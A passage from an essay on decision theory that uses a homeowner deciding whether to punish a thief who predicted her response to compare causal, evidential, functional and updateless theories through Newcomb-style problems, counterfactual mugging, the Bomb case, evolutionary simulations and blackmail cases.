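A small change to the transparent boxes gives a closer match to punishment. Suppose the predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that the player would leave the $1,000 on seeing the large box empty. The best policy is then to take both boxes if the large one is full and leave the $1,000 if it is empty. This policy is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990 on average, against $11,000 for always taking both. One time in a hundred, a player who follows it finds the large box empty, leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing. People who are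 comfortable paying the driver may well balk at this, but the updateless owner does the same thing when she punishes.

The set-up must also specify what the thief predicts. Suppose he predicts only whether the owner will punish someone tonight, and stays away if he thinks she will. She then has nobody to punish, so acting on his prediction makes it false. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this kind of circle by having predictors forecast the agent's decision rule, or her response to one particular observation. If the thief forecasts what the owner would do on finding a theft, he can be right even if he never steals from her.

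### Choosing the policy first

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the procedure in two steps. Before using any observation, the agent scores every possible mapping f from observations to actions:

EU(f) = the sum, over all histories E, of M(f, E) × U(E)

Here M(f, E) is the probability of history E if she implements f, and U(E) is how good that history would be. She picks the mapping with the highest score, f\*. Then she observes X and does whatever f\* assigns to X, without calculating expected utility again.

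The owner may find either a theft or an untouched house, and she has a decision to make only after a theft. The procedure makes her choose as if she were still abroad, so at r = 0.9 the scores are the same as with the sealed order, −110 for the mapping that assigns punishment to a theft and −900 for the one that assigns leniency. She therefore adopts the first mapping and follows it when she comes home and sees the broken window.

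A punisher who sets aside having seen the offence can still use evidence, because the best mapping usually gives different responses to different observations. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai shows this with an urn of five red and five white balls. As someone draws the balls, an agent has to state the probability that each will be red. The rule with the best average score is to report the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, as ordinary updating would. The two methods give different answers only when what happens in one possible history depends on what the agent would do in another. The thief creates such a dependence by staying away from owners who would punish him if he came.

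Soares and Fallenstein make the refusal to update seem less arbitrary by having the agent act as if she couldn't tell whether she was really making the observation or was only part of somebody's prediction. When the thief imagines how the owner would respond, the imagined owner also sees a broken window. So seeing a broken window doesn't distinguish the real decision from the imagined one, and whatever rule the owner applies when she sees it applies to both.

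The two authors also point out that an agent who selects policies can always choose one that imitates updating, while an updating agent can't always imitate the best policy, so choosing a policy is never worse when judged in advance. This can't settle the dispute by itself, because the dispute is about whether the owner should still judge in advance after the theft. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes describing the same behaviour as cooperation with one's past self. On that reading, the owner punishes out of loyalty to an earlier self who would have wanted the protection, not because she finds that punishment serves her present interests.

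### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) presents a pure case of paying for a benefit you can no longer receive. Omega, a perfectly honest superhuman predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 after tails. You had no warning of the game and will never meet Omega again.

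Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying simply costs $100. CDT and EDT agents refuse when Omega asks, although, as *Updateless Decision Theory* notes, both would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked them beforehand. An updateless agent pays.

The hitchhiker gets her life in return for her $1,000, but someone who pays Omega gets nothing. Nesov stipulates that there is no parallel world in which the coin fell the other way and another version of her has the money. The robbed owner is in a similar position. In most of the histories that made her policy worth adopting, the thief predicted her response correctly and left her alone, but she is not in one of them. However, her policy makes the bad history less likely, so she has to punish less often, whereas the agent's policy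 has no effect on Omega's fair coin.

A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a variant in which refusing is harder to defend. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up $9,900 ahead whichever way it lands, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. This shows that an agent who cares only about the side of the coin she sees can be certain to end up worse off. It doesn't show that she should pay in Nesov's original game, or that the owner should punish, because in those cases the agent never recovers what she gives up.

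### Six theories on two axes

Updatelessness and acausal dependence are separate ideas, and MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by both. One axis divides theories into evidential, causal and functional. The other concerns what the agent is choosing. An updateful agent chooses an act and takes her observations as given. An updateless agent chooses a decision rule and doesn't condition on her observations, and she needs to do both. If the owner chose among rules but still took the theft as given, she would lose 1,100 under every rule that punished and 1,000 under every rule that spared, so she would still choose not to punish.

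Combining the axes gives six theories. Plain CDT and EDT are updateful, while FDT is updateless.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
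| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Surprisingly, an updateless CDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem but defects against her twin. She takes one box because the predictor studied her decision rule. In the causal diagram, an arrow runs from her rule to the prediction, so intervening on the rule changes the prediction. No arrow runs from her rule to her twin's. Both rules come from the same source code, but intervening on what one agent's code compiles into leaves the other's unchanged. She therefore treats her twin's choice as fixed and defects. An FDT agent cooperates because she intervenes on how the code compiles everywhere.

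An updateless CDT owner therefore punishes a thief who studied the rule she is choosing, but not one who relied on the former friend's account from last year, because later changes to her rule couldn't alter that account. The theory is an awkward compromise even when it punishes. Most people who accept CDT do so because they think only the effects of a present choice should count, and an owner standing beside a broken window can't cause the thief to have studied a different rule. She has to pretend she is setting her rule at some earlier time to count the prediction.

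Updateless EDT may be more useful because it needs no theory of logical dependence. An owner who follows it asks how owners with each decision rule tend to fare, and she needs only correlations to answer that. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers consider badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. If so, the case for punishing a thief after the fact depends more on the owner's refusal to update than on anything specific to FDT.

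### A policy-maker's comparison

Sjölander's proposed score for decision theories involves "policy" in a different sense, since an official decides which theory everybody should learn. Nobody in this comparison has to disregard an observation, because the official decides before anyone makes a prediction and considers only what teaching the theory would cause.

For Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, the answer depends on how far the teaching would change the predictor's forecasts. Let Δ be the amount by which teaching everyone CDT instead of EDT would raise the probability that the predictor expects a player to take both boxes. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. CDT does better if

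Δ < x / z

With the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, that means a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the predictor uses only a player's age, sex and education, teaching her a new theory doesn't change the forecast, and CDT wins. But the forecast may well depend on the theory she has learned if the predictor watches her eye movements or neural activity, in which case EDT wins.

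Sjölander's own proposal, personal decision theory, does no better than CDT here. An agent who follows it also takes both boxes, because the predictor made its forecast before she acts. The proof that the theory is optimal assumes that a person's decision theory affects her welfare only through her acts. Newcomb's predictor breaks this assumption by responding to the theory itself.

Sjölander doesn't discuss punishment, but the same comparison applies. If thieves predict newly taught owners with 90 per cent accuracy, an official should teach people to punish, since owners will then lose 110 each on average instead of 900. If thieves choose houses by their address, teaching people to punish prevents no thefts and adds 100 to the loss from each one. As before, a causal theorist can accept both conclusions and still spare a thief who has already come.

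### Which prior

An updateless agent needs a prior, meaning the probabilities she had, or should have had, before the observations she sets aside. The recommendation to punish depends heavily on this prior.

Some thieves never consider how their victims will respond. Macé, Clifton and Kollin study the same complication in *Open-minded updatelessness*, using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. Alice's opponent moves first. A normal opponent predicts her perfectly and swerves if she would drive on regardless, but a "crazy" one always drives on. Alice loses 10 if they crash and 1 if she swerves. If she assigns probability p to the crazy type, a policy of always driving on has an expected payoff of −10p, while a policy of swerving when the opponent drives on has a payoff of −1. She should therefore be willing to swerve if p is more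 than one tenth.

Let c be the owner's prior probability that any thief who considers her house is of the indifferent kind, who steals whatever she would do. Suppose the others predict her with 90 per cent accuracy. Her policies are then worth:

- punish: −1,100 × (c + 0.1 × (1 − c)) = −110 − 990c
- spare: −1,000 × (c + 0.9 × (1 − c)) = −900 − 100c

Punishing is better as long as c is below about 0.89. At c = 0.5, for example, she expects to lose 605 by punishing and 950 by sparing. Half of all thieves are indifferent and always rob her, while only one in ten of the rest does under this policy. If she comes home to a theft, the probability that the thief was indifferent is therefore 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91 per cent. The updateless owner punishes him anyway. She would make an exception only if she could recognise indifferent thieves by some sign that the others couldn't fake.

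She also has to choose when to fix her prior. If she fixes it after finding the theft, the theft has probability 1 and she spares the thief. Commenters on Nesov's post met this problem early. One proposed doing whatever your past self would have committed to with perfect knowledge, then noticed that perfect knowledge would include how the coin would land. Another observed that an agent built for a world where the coin lands tails, with a prior that never included heads, has no reason to pay. Likewise, if someone programmes a robot after the burglary to manage the owner's affairs, and the robot starts out certain that the burglary happened, it would let the thief go.

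Fixing the prior too early causes the opposite trouble. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, imagines an agent that initially sees a 50 per cent chance of ending up in a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. If the reward is large enough, the agent refuses to pay Omega even after learning that it is on Earth and will never meet a lizard. A commenter on Nesov's post makes a similar point with "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If you will meet one of the two, paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33 per cent.

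Suppose the owner once thought there might be a rich admirer of mercy who would give 10,000 to anyone he expected to forgive a theft. At r = 0.9, punishing is worth 790 more to her than sparing, so a prior probability of 8 per cent that he exists is enough to make sparing the better policy. If she is strictly updateless from that prior, she keeps sparing thieves even after learning that he doesn't exist.

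Her prior should therefore include what she has learned about thieves and benefactors in general, but not the fact that this thief came. The natural prior is what she believed just before he made his prediction, and the figures of −110 and −900 are based on it. Nobody has a general rule for reconstructing a prior in this way, but Demski points out that somebody always has to do it for problems like counterfactual mugging, which begin by telling the agent what has already happened.

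Demski's version of the mugging shows how hard such a rule would be to find. Omega returns every week, forever, and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If paying was a good policy in the first week, it is equally good in the hundredth, so a strictly updateless agent never stops paying. Demski suggests that an agent might eventually update on each old fact, which would let it pay for a while and then stop. This is a tentative suggestion about what learning seems to require. If it is right, an owner's reason to punish an old theft could also lapse with time.

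Macé and colleagues consider an agent who hadn't thought of some possibility. When their "open-minded" agent becomes aware of it, she works out what prior she should have given it at the start and switches to the policy that looks best under that prior. An owner who had never thought of indifferent thieves might do this when she finds the theft. If she decides that c should have been 0.95, she spares the thief.

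A clever thief who is not indifferent can exploit this, because he foresees that robbing the owner will make her think of indifferent thieves and then let him go. In the game of Chicken, a normal opponent can exploit Alice in the same way by driving on. Macé and colleagues accept the risk because they think it is worse to stay committed to a policy based on a prior one now considers wrong. For the owner, though, the safeguard against a bad prior partly restores the weakness that led her to become updateless.

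### Verdicts on the sealed order and the seen theft

The verdicts in this table assume that r = 0.9, that the thief studied the owner's own decision rule, that she fixes any prior as of just before he studied it, and that indifferent thieves are rare.

| Theory | Sealed order | Seen theft |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Spare | Spare |
| Personal decision theory | Spare | Spare |
| EDT | Punish | Spare |
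| Updateful FDT | Punish | Spare |
| Updateless CDT | Punish | Punish |
| Updateless EDT | Punish | Punish |
| FDT | Punish | Punish |

If the thief relied on the former friend's old account of how the owner reasons, only the two entries for updateless CDT change, both to "spare". If he relied only on which side of town she lives on, every owner spares him, except possibly one who uses evidential decision theory.

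## Whether punishing at a known loss can be rational

An owner who follows functional decision theory (FDT) comes home to the broken window and knows that the thief misjudged her. She is certain that punishing him will only add 100 to her loss, but she punishes him anyway. Many philosophers think a theory with this consequence must be wrong.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, states a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which would explain their reaction. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. Expected utility is a tool for handling uncertainty, and she has none. A careful reasoner might never be completely certain of anything, but MacAskill thinks a similar principle for near certainty would work just as well.

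### The Bomb case

In MacAskill's main example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The Right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The Left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and so had put a bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life, she is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

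CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left and burns. By her calculation, a policy of taking Left loses nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake, while taking Right always costs $100. She therefore prefers Left as long as burning to death is less bad than losing 100 trillion trillion dollars.

The robbed owner is in the same position, with a much smaller loss and a much worse predictor. Suppose she would die if she punished the thief, and she values her life at 10 million. By the formula for the sealed order, she should still punish him if his accuracy in predicting her is above about 0.9999. Gauthier's ban on apocalyptic threats would rule this out, but the FDT calculation contains no such limit. Anyone who defends the ordinary punishment on the basis of average losses must either accept this one too or explain why average losses no longer matter.

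Abram Demski defended the FDT verdict in comments on MacAskill's essay. The description of Bomb includes the predictor's error rate, so it also covers the cases in which the predictor was right, and Demski thinks we should score a policy across all the cases. He compares the critic to a gambler who takes a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. MacAskill objects that judging choices by earlier probabilities would be absurd in other situations. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but finds she prefers hummus should obviously choose hummus. Demski agrees that she should, because even beforehand the best policy was to choose whichever she turned out to like.

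That answers the sandwich example, but the comparison with the gambler is incomplete. The gambler has lost his stake once the dice have fallen, whereas the owner still has her 100. She is more like someone who bet on credit, lost, and can leave without paying or suffering any consequences. The two sides disagree about whether such a person has a reason to pay.

Another commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb, and an FDT agent survives. She burns only if the simulation saw a bomb too. The owner can't avoid the loss this way, because the thief imagines an owner who has also found a broken window.

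*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a 2026 defence of the theory, makes the verdict on Bomb look less strange by retelling the case as a ransomware attack. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. Attacking a company that refuses to pay wastes his effort and attracts the police, so he attacks only companies that he predicts will pay. A company with a policy of refusing is almost never attacked, but once in a trillion trillion times the criminal predicts wrongly and attacks it anyway. Refusing looks like ordinary firmness in this version, though the unlucky company still loses data it could have recovered for $100. The essay concludes that critics are judging the one bad outcome while defenders are judging the whole policy, and that the word "rational" probably cannot settle which of them is correct.

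### Which predictions count

MacAskill also argues that FDT relies on a sharp distinction between prediction and mere correlation, when the difference between them is one of degree. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. An FDT agent ignores this correlation and takes both boxes. Now suppose a person inspects the gene and puts in the money. MacAskill assumes that defenders of FDT would want the agent to take one box, because someone is now making a prediction. But that person might understand only some of what she is doing, or almost none of it. As her understanding grows, the recommendation must suddenly change at some point, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical difference could matter so much. Burglars vary in the same way, from those who choose houses by address to those who think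 through how an owner would deliberate.

Demski replies that ordinary expected-utility reasoning also has sudden switches, since an agent rejects an option worth 0.999 for one worth 1. This misses part of the complaint, because the choice hardly matters when two options are worth almost the same, whereas in MacAskill's example the values themselves jump.

Treating dependence as a matter of degree is more helpful. Demski imagines a predictor who predicts people's choices from their nationality, and a Scot who takes both boxes because of a fairy tale that a tenth of Scots read as children. If the Scot imagines choosing differently, she should perhaps imagine that tenth choosing differently too, which would shift the prediction slightly.

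*Pragmatic FDT* has the agent weigh each possible dependence by the probability that it is real. Let d be the owner's probability that the thief's prediction depends on her reasoning, in which case his accuracy is 0.9. Otherwise, suppose he comes with probability 0.9 whatever she would do. Her policies are then worth:

- punish: −110d − 990(1 − d)
- spare: −900

Punishing is better once d is above about 0.10. Its value rises smoothly with d, and the two policies are worth the same at that threshold, so a tiny difference in d there can change her choice but has little effect on how well she does.

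The essay accepts that the recommendation can still change more than once as predictors improve. Its agent takes both boxes when the predictor relies on nationality, usually takes both when the predictor is merely a good judge of people, and takes one when the predictor runs a simulation. If she can also tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box there and both in reality. By the same reasoning, an owner who could tell whether she was in a thief's simulation would punish the simulated thief and spare the real one.

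MacAskill's deeper worry is that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes are running the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute the same thing if the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, but different things if the sign has its usual meaning. Nothing inside the calculators determines what the sign means. If symbols can be reinterpreted freely enough, part of the American economy might count as running the agent's algorithm, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing with her decision.

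Demski thinks we need facts about which computations are running for other purposes too, such as saying whether an organism is suffering. *Pragmatic FDT* tries to do without them. It counts two processes as equivalent if the agent can find a way to relabel one's inputs and outputs to match the other's, test the match, and gain from it. The two calculators easily meet these conditions. Nobody has found a usable match between a person's brain and the economy, so the agent ignores that possibility. When she finds no match worth using, she follows CDT.

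This is a reasonable way to handle calculators and copied programs, but it gives the owner little help. The suggested tests include comparing the two processes on many inputs and checking a predictor's record with randomised trials. She can't do any of this with a burglar who has already left. Unless she has other good evidence about how he made his prediction, she will follow CDT and spare him.

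### Better to be irrational

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he grants that FDT agents can do better on average but denies that this makes their choices rational. He points out that decision theorists have long accepted that people are sometimes better off being irrational. In his example, someone can avoid ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay. The victim is certain never to face anything similar again. Schwarz thinks refusing would be insane. People who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, but this victim already has been, and "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". Similarly, the robbed owner can't choose not to have been robbed.

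Schwarz admits that this is not much of an argument, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

Some defenders reply that the victim shouldn't assume she is real, since she might be the version the predictor is imagining. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* goes further and argues that when the same algorithm runs in several places, there is no further fact about which of them is really "you". Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. He seems right about an owner whose thief has only made a rough guess, because the guess doesn't contain anyone she could be. If the thief ran a conscious simulation, the defenders' reply is stronger, but then, as Neal's argument implies, a CDT owner may also have a reason to punish.

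Yudkowsky and Soares have a better answer to the charge that predictors merely reward irrational people. They agree that this can happen. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers always choose the act that comes first in the alphabet. These followers would do very well if a predictor rewarded everyone who used that rule and punished everyone else. But we already know the rule is bad because it fails in almost every other situation. To dismiss FDT in the same way, a critic would need independent evidence that it is a bad theory, and can't just assume that its choices are irrational.

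Schwarz offers a case that might supply such evidence. A man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. An FDT agent therefore has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent with the same father has none and enjoys his life.

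A commenter on Schwarz's blog replied that FDT agents who choose not to have children are less likely to exist. Schwarz had not meant the father's choice to be a perfect guide to the son's, and he said he couldn't see any statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. The CDT son benefits from his father's way of reasoning without suffering its drawbacks. Similarly, an owner who doesn't punish thefts can benefit if most of her neighbours do and burglars therefore avoid the street. These cases show that FDT agents can do worse than the people around them, but not that they would be better off if their whole family or street reasoned causally.

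### Who ends up richer

Suppose that thieves with an accuracy of 0.9 consider robbing 1,000 owners who would punish them and 1,000 who would not.

| | Owners who punish | Owners who spare |
|---|---|---|
| Number robbed | 100 | 900 |
| Average loss among all owners | 110 | 900 |
| Average loss among robbed owners | 1,100 | 1,000 |

Both sides can accept every figure in the table. A defender of FDT points to the averages for all owners, while Schwarz would point to those for robbed owners. He thinks we should test a theory by how well it does across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them. Selfish CDT agents generally do better by that test, because each problem begins after the theft.

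MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares move between several measures of success without choosing one. They sometimes compare how much agents win over repeated trials, sometimes what an agent can expect in advance, and sometimes what a theory tends to achieve in practice. If "expected utility" is the measure, the argument is circular, because the theories disagree about how to calculate it.

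Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that everyone would be glad to hear that their daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They think it would be strange to hide textbooks on the correct theory from her in case she read them and did worse. MacAskill replies that the theory he would want his daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else. He adds that a real person would do better with simple rules of thumb than with any of these theories, because no brain could do the calculations all day.

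Another argument against CDT considers a single agent's choice instead of comparing groups of people. In a case called Death in Damascus, Death predicts perfectly which of two cities a traveller will be in tomorrow and waits for her there. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to her. For $1, she can buy a truly random coin that Death cannot predict, and letting it choose the city would give her an even chance of survival. Yudkowsky and Soares show that a CDT agent turns the coin down. She treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so she acts as if she already had at least an even chance without it. *Pragmatic FDT* cites a related 2021 result by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, in which a CDT agent facing a reliable predictor willingly takes a bet that loses money on average.

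These cases are serious problems for CDT, although Schwarz says most causal theorists don't accept that their theory gets them wrong. The cases don't support punishing a thief after the fact, however. An EDT agent would buy the coin, because she knows that without it she will meet Death wherever she goes, but she would still spare a thief who had already robbed her.

### Fair problems

No decision theory can do best in every problem, because someone could always reward people for following a rival theory. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. The one-off theft case is fair in this sense if the thief responds only to whether the owner would punish him, but not if he robs her because he saw a book on FDT on her shelf and dislikes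 the theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't state this fairness condition precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but the FDT agent is always punished and other agents may not be. A fair comparison would give a CDT agent the same problem with a copy of herself, but nobody has a general method for converting a problem that is unfair to one theory into the equivalent problem for another.

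Schwarz finds a more basic difficulty in the words "depends only on". If they mean evidential dependence, EDT will often do best. If they mean causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. A causal theorist would say the same of the theft, since the owner's loss depends on a prediction she can no longer affect. So the two sides can't agree on which problems are fair without first settling their original dispute about which kind of dependence matters.

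Demski suggests avoiding the word. He represents each problem as a single-player game that shows every point where the player might have to choose and what she would know there. Such a game contains only choices, chances and payoffs, so nobody in it can reward her for following a particular theory. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value from the start of the game, which for the owner means punishing. But a causal theorist will insist that her plan should also be best from the point after the theft, which is the requirement that Selten's subgame perfection adds. Demski's definition is clear, but it leaves this requirement out, so it can't justify leaving it out.

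*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 defence of FDT, argues that unfair problems cancel out. In "Newcomb's Revenge", someone offers the agent $1,000 and adds $1,000,000 if a simulation of her takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The simulation believes it faces the ordinary problem. A CDT agent gets $1,001,000 and an FDT agent gets $1,000. In "Newcomb's Apology", the agent gets the million if she would take one box, so the results are reversed. If the two problems are equally likely, neither theory gains an advantage from them, and FDT stays ahead because it does better in Newcomb's problem itself.

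This assumes that each unfair problem is as likely as its mirror image. In practice, some may be much more common than others. A commenter proposed a rival definition of unfairness under which Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the predictor punishes people for choosing the act with the best causal effects.

### An evolutionary test

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tried to settle the question with simulations. He programmed populations of agents to play games repeatedly. In each generation he copied 1 per cent of the agents and removed 1 per cent, with high scorers more likely to be copied and low scorers more likely to be removed. Another 0.1 per cent changed type at random. The crucial assumption was that agents could guess each other's type or next move with better than chance accuracy.

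A population of 10,000 agents played one-off prisoner's dilemmas. It began with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, with the defectors representing CDT agents. If both players cooperated, each got 7, and if both defected, each got 4. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. Each player received a signal of the other's type that was 90 per cent accurate, and FDT agents cooperated only when it identified another FDT agent. In the first generation, FDT agents could expect 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they came to dominate the population. When the signal was only 60 per cent accurate, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. They began to take over when accuracy reached about 65 per cent.

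FDT agents also took over quickly in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the predictor was 99 per cent accurate, even if everyone began as a CDT agent. In the third game, players had to guess two-thirds of the average guess, and the population settled at about 78 per cent FDT and 22 per cent CDT. Topper had CDT agents ignore other CDT agents when estimating the average, which he admits may oversimplify how they would reason.

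None of the games involves a threat or a punishment. The transparent boxes come closest, but there the agent takes a loss after her policy has succeeded, whereas a punisher takes one after deterrence has failed. If Topper added the theft case, the punishers would presumably spread. But this would only repeat the calculation of average losses, because selection in the model works on average scores. Schwarz rejects that measure, so the result would give him no reason to change his view.

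Selection also couldn't show that the successful owners were following FDT. Schwarz points out that CDT agents with a vengeful streak rarely receive blackmail demands either. A vengeful CDT owner would lose the same 110 on average as an FDT owner and spread just as fast. The two would differ only when they met thieves who ignore how their victims would respond. An FDT owner who knew a thief was of that kind would spare him, but a vengeful CDT owner would still give up 100 to punish him.

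Topper's agents also can't fake their signals. Suppose some owners look exactly like punishers but spare any thief who comes. They would suffer as many thefts as punishers but avoid the added loss from punishing, so they would lose 100 on average instead of 110. They would displace the punishers until thieves stopped trusting the signal. A policy of punishing can survive selection only if it is hard to look like a punisher without being one.

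### Different questions

MacAskill suggests that FDT and CDT aren't rivals. CDT is a test of which act is right, while most of the arguments for FDT concern which decision procedure would serve an agent best over her life. A causal theorist can answer both questions by judging everything, including acts, characters and rules, by its effects, an approach MacAskill calls global CDT. On this view, the owner's best act after a theft is to spare the thief, even though the best character for her to have beforehand was one that would punish him. These claims are compatible, as are Lewis's separate verdicts on forming an intention and carrying it out.

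*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) quotes a correspondent who proposes a different way to reconcile the two sides. He suggests that people's decision theories are fine but that people misdescribe problems involving good predictors. FDT would then be a way of writing such problems down, after which ordinary game theory would give the right answer. This works well for a sealed order, but it doesn't settle the case of a theft she has seen, because game theorists who insist on subgame perfection will still tell her to spare the thief.

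MacAskill's division explains why the two sides can agree on every figure and still disagree about the owner. Demski accepts that the questions are different but denies that they can have conflicting answers. In his view, the best procedure should lead to the best policy, and the best policy should consist of the best acts. He objects to CDT because its followers would often choose to follow FDT in later problems, whereas FDT agents would choose to keep their own theory. A causal theorist can reply that becoming someone who makes mistakes is often useful, as it was for Parfit's threatened father, who took a drug that made him temporarily insane.

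Even if both sides accepted the division, they would still disagree about what the owner should do when she finds the broken window. If she knows that punishing is the wrong act but that being a punisher was the right character to have, she can't act on both judgments. If she is free to reconsider, she has every reason to let the thief go, and a thief who foresees this will rob her. If she isn't free to reconsider, her character binds her like a contract with her lawyer, and her only choice was whether to acquire it.

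Global CDT and FDT would also disagree about what character the owner should have. Global CDT evaluates a character by its effects. Suppose the thief relies on the former friend's old account of the owner, which nothing she does today can change. Global CDT then gives the owner no reason to become a punisher now. FDT still gives her one, provided that the account captures the reasoning she is now going through. To agree on which policy she should have, the two sides would first have to agree on whether a prediction can be a reason to adopt a policy that didn't cause it.

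## What happens when the target refuses to be threatened

A policy of punishing thieves protects the owner only if thieves adjust their behaviour to it. But a thief might do better by adopting his own policy of ignoring her threats. The case for ignoring a threat is clearest when the person threatened has done nothing wrong.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer who has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it were published. She has written a program that, once started, will publish it unless he sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to ruin herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that he will pay. He now receives a letter telling him that it is running.

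A victim who follows CDT pays because he would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. An EDT victim pays too, because he already knows that the program is running. The blackmailer can foresee both decisions, so she chooses CDT and EDT agents to blackmail. Either of them would gladly have committed to refusing before she made her prediction.

An FDT victim compares policies. Suppose the blackmailer always recognises people who would pay, but with probability e she mistakes someone who would refuse for someone who would pay. The policies are then worth:

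- pay: −1,000
- refuse: −1,000,000 × e

Refusing is better if e is below 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. At an error rate of 0.09 per cent, refusing loses $900 on average, so the FDT victim refuses even after receiving the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares say he would pay at an error rate of "0.011%", but this must be a slip for 0.11 per cent, because refusing would lose only $110 on average at 0.011 per cent, compared with $1,100 at 0.11 per cent.

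A victim who refuses a blackmailer who wrongly expected him to pay loses $1,000,000 to save $1,000. The owner who punishes a thief who misjudged her is in the same position, except that she loses only 100. Anyone who agrees with Schwarz that the owner should not punish the thief will find the victim's refusal much harder to accept than the punishment.

Refusing also requires a far better predictor than punishing does. Let k be the sum the blackmailer demands and D the harm she threatens, and suppose she recognises payers and refusers with the same accuracy, r. Refusing is better when

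(1 − r) × D < r × k

which rearranges to

r > D / (D + k)

| Harm threatened, for a demand of $1,000 | Accuracy above which an FDT victim refuses |
|---|---|
| $1,500 | 0.600 |
| $10,000 | 0.909 |
| $100,000 | 0.990 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.999 |

In the one-off theft case, the owner needed an accuracy of only 0.524, because punishing adds only a tenth to her existing loss. The top row of the table has the same proportions as Soares and Fallenstein's "counterfactual blackmail" case, in which a researcher's virus will cost a trading system $150 million unless it pays him $100 million. An FDT system could refuse to pay even if the researcher were fairly poor at predicting its behavior.

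Refusal works in these stories because carrying out the threat hurts the blackmailer. She gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if he doesn't, so she should start the program only if she thinks the chance of payment is above 99.9 per cent. If carrying out the threat cost her only $10, she should threaten anyone with more than about a 1 per cent chance of paying. She would then threaten many people who were going to refuse, so refusing would give them little protection.

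The blackmailer might also start the program without predicting what the victim will do, which for the victim is another source of error. An FDT victim pays if there is more than a 0.1 per cent chance that he is dealing with a blackmailer who makes no prediction.

### XOR blackmail

CDT and EDT agents both pay the mechanical blackmailer. The two theories disagree in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

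A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for his honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. He also predicts, without error, whether she would pay him $1,000 if she received a certain letter. He sends the letter if she has no termites and would pay, or if she has termites and wouldn't pay. Otherwise he sends nothing. The letter explains all this and asks for the money.

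Once the letter arrives, an EDT homeowner reasons that if she pays, she has no termites, and if she refuses, she has them. Paying is better news, so she pays. But her payment does nothing about termites. Suppose the rumour has a 1 per cent chance of being true. Before the letter, the two policies are worth:

- pay: 0.01 × (−1,000,000) + 0.99 × (−1,000) = −10,990
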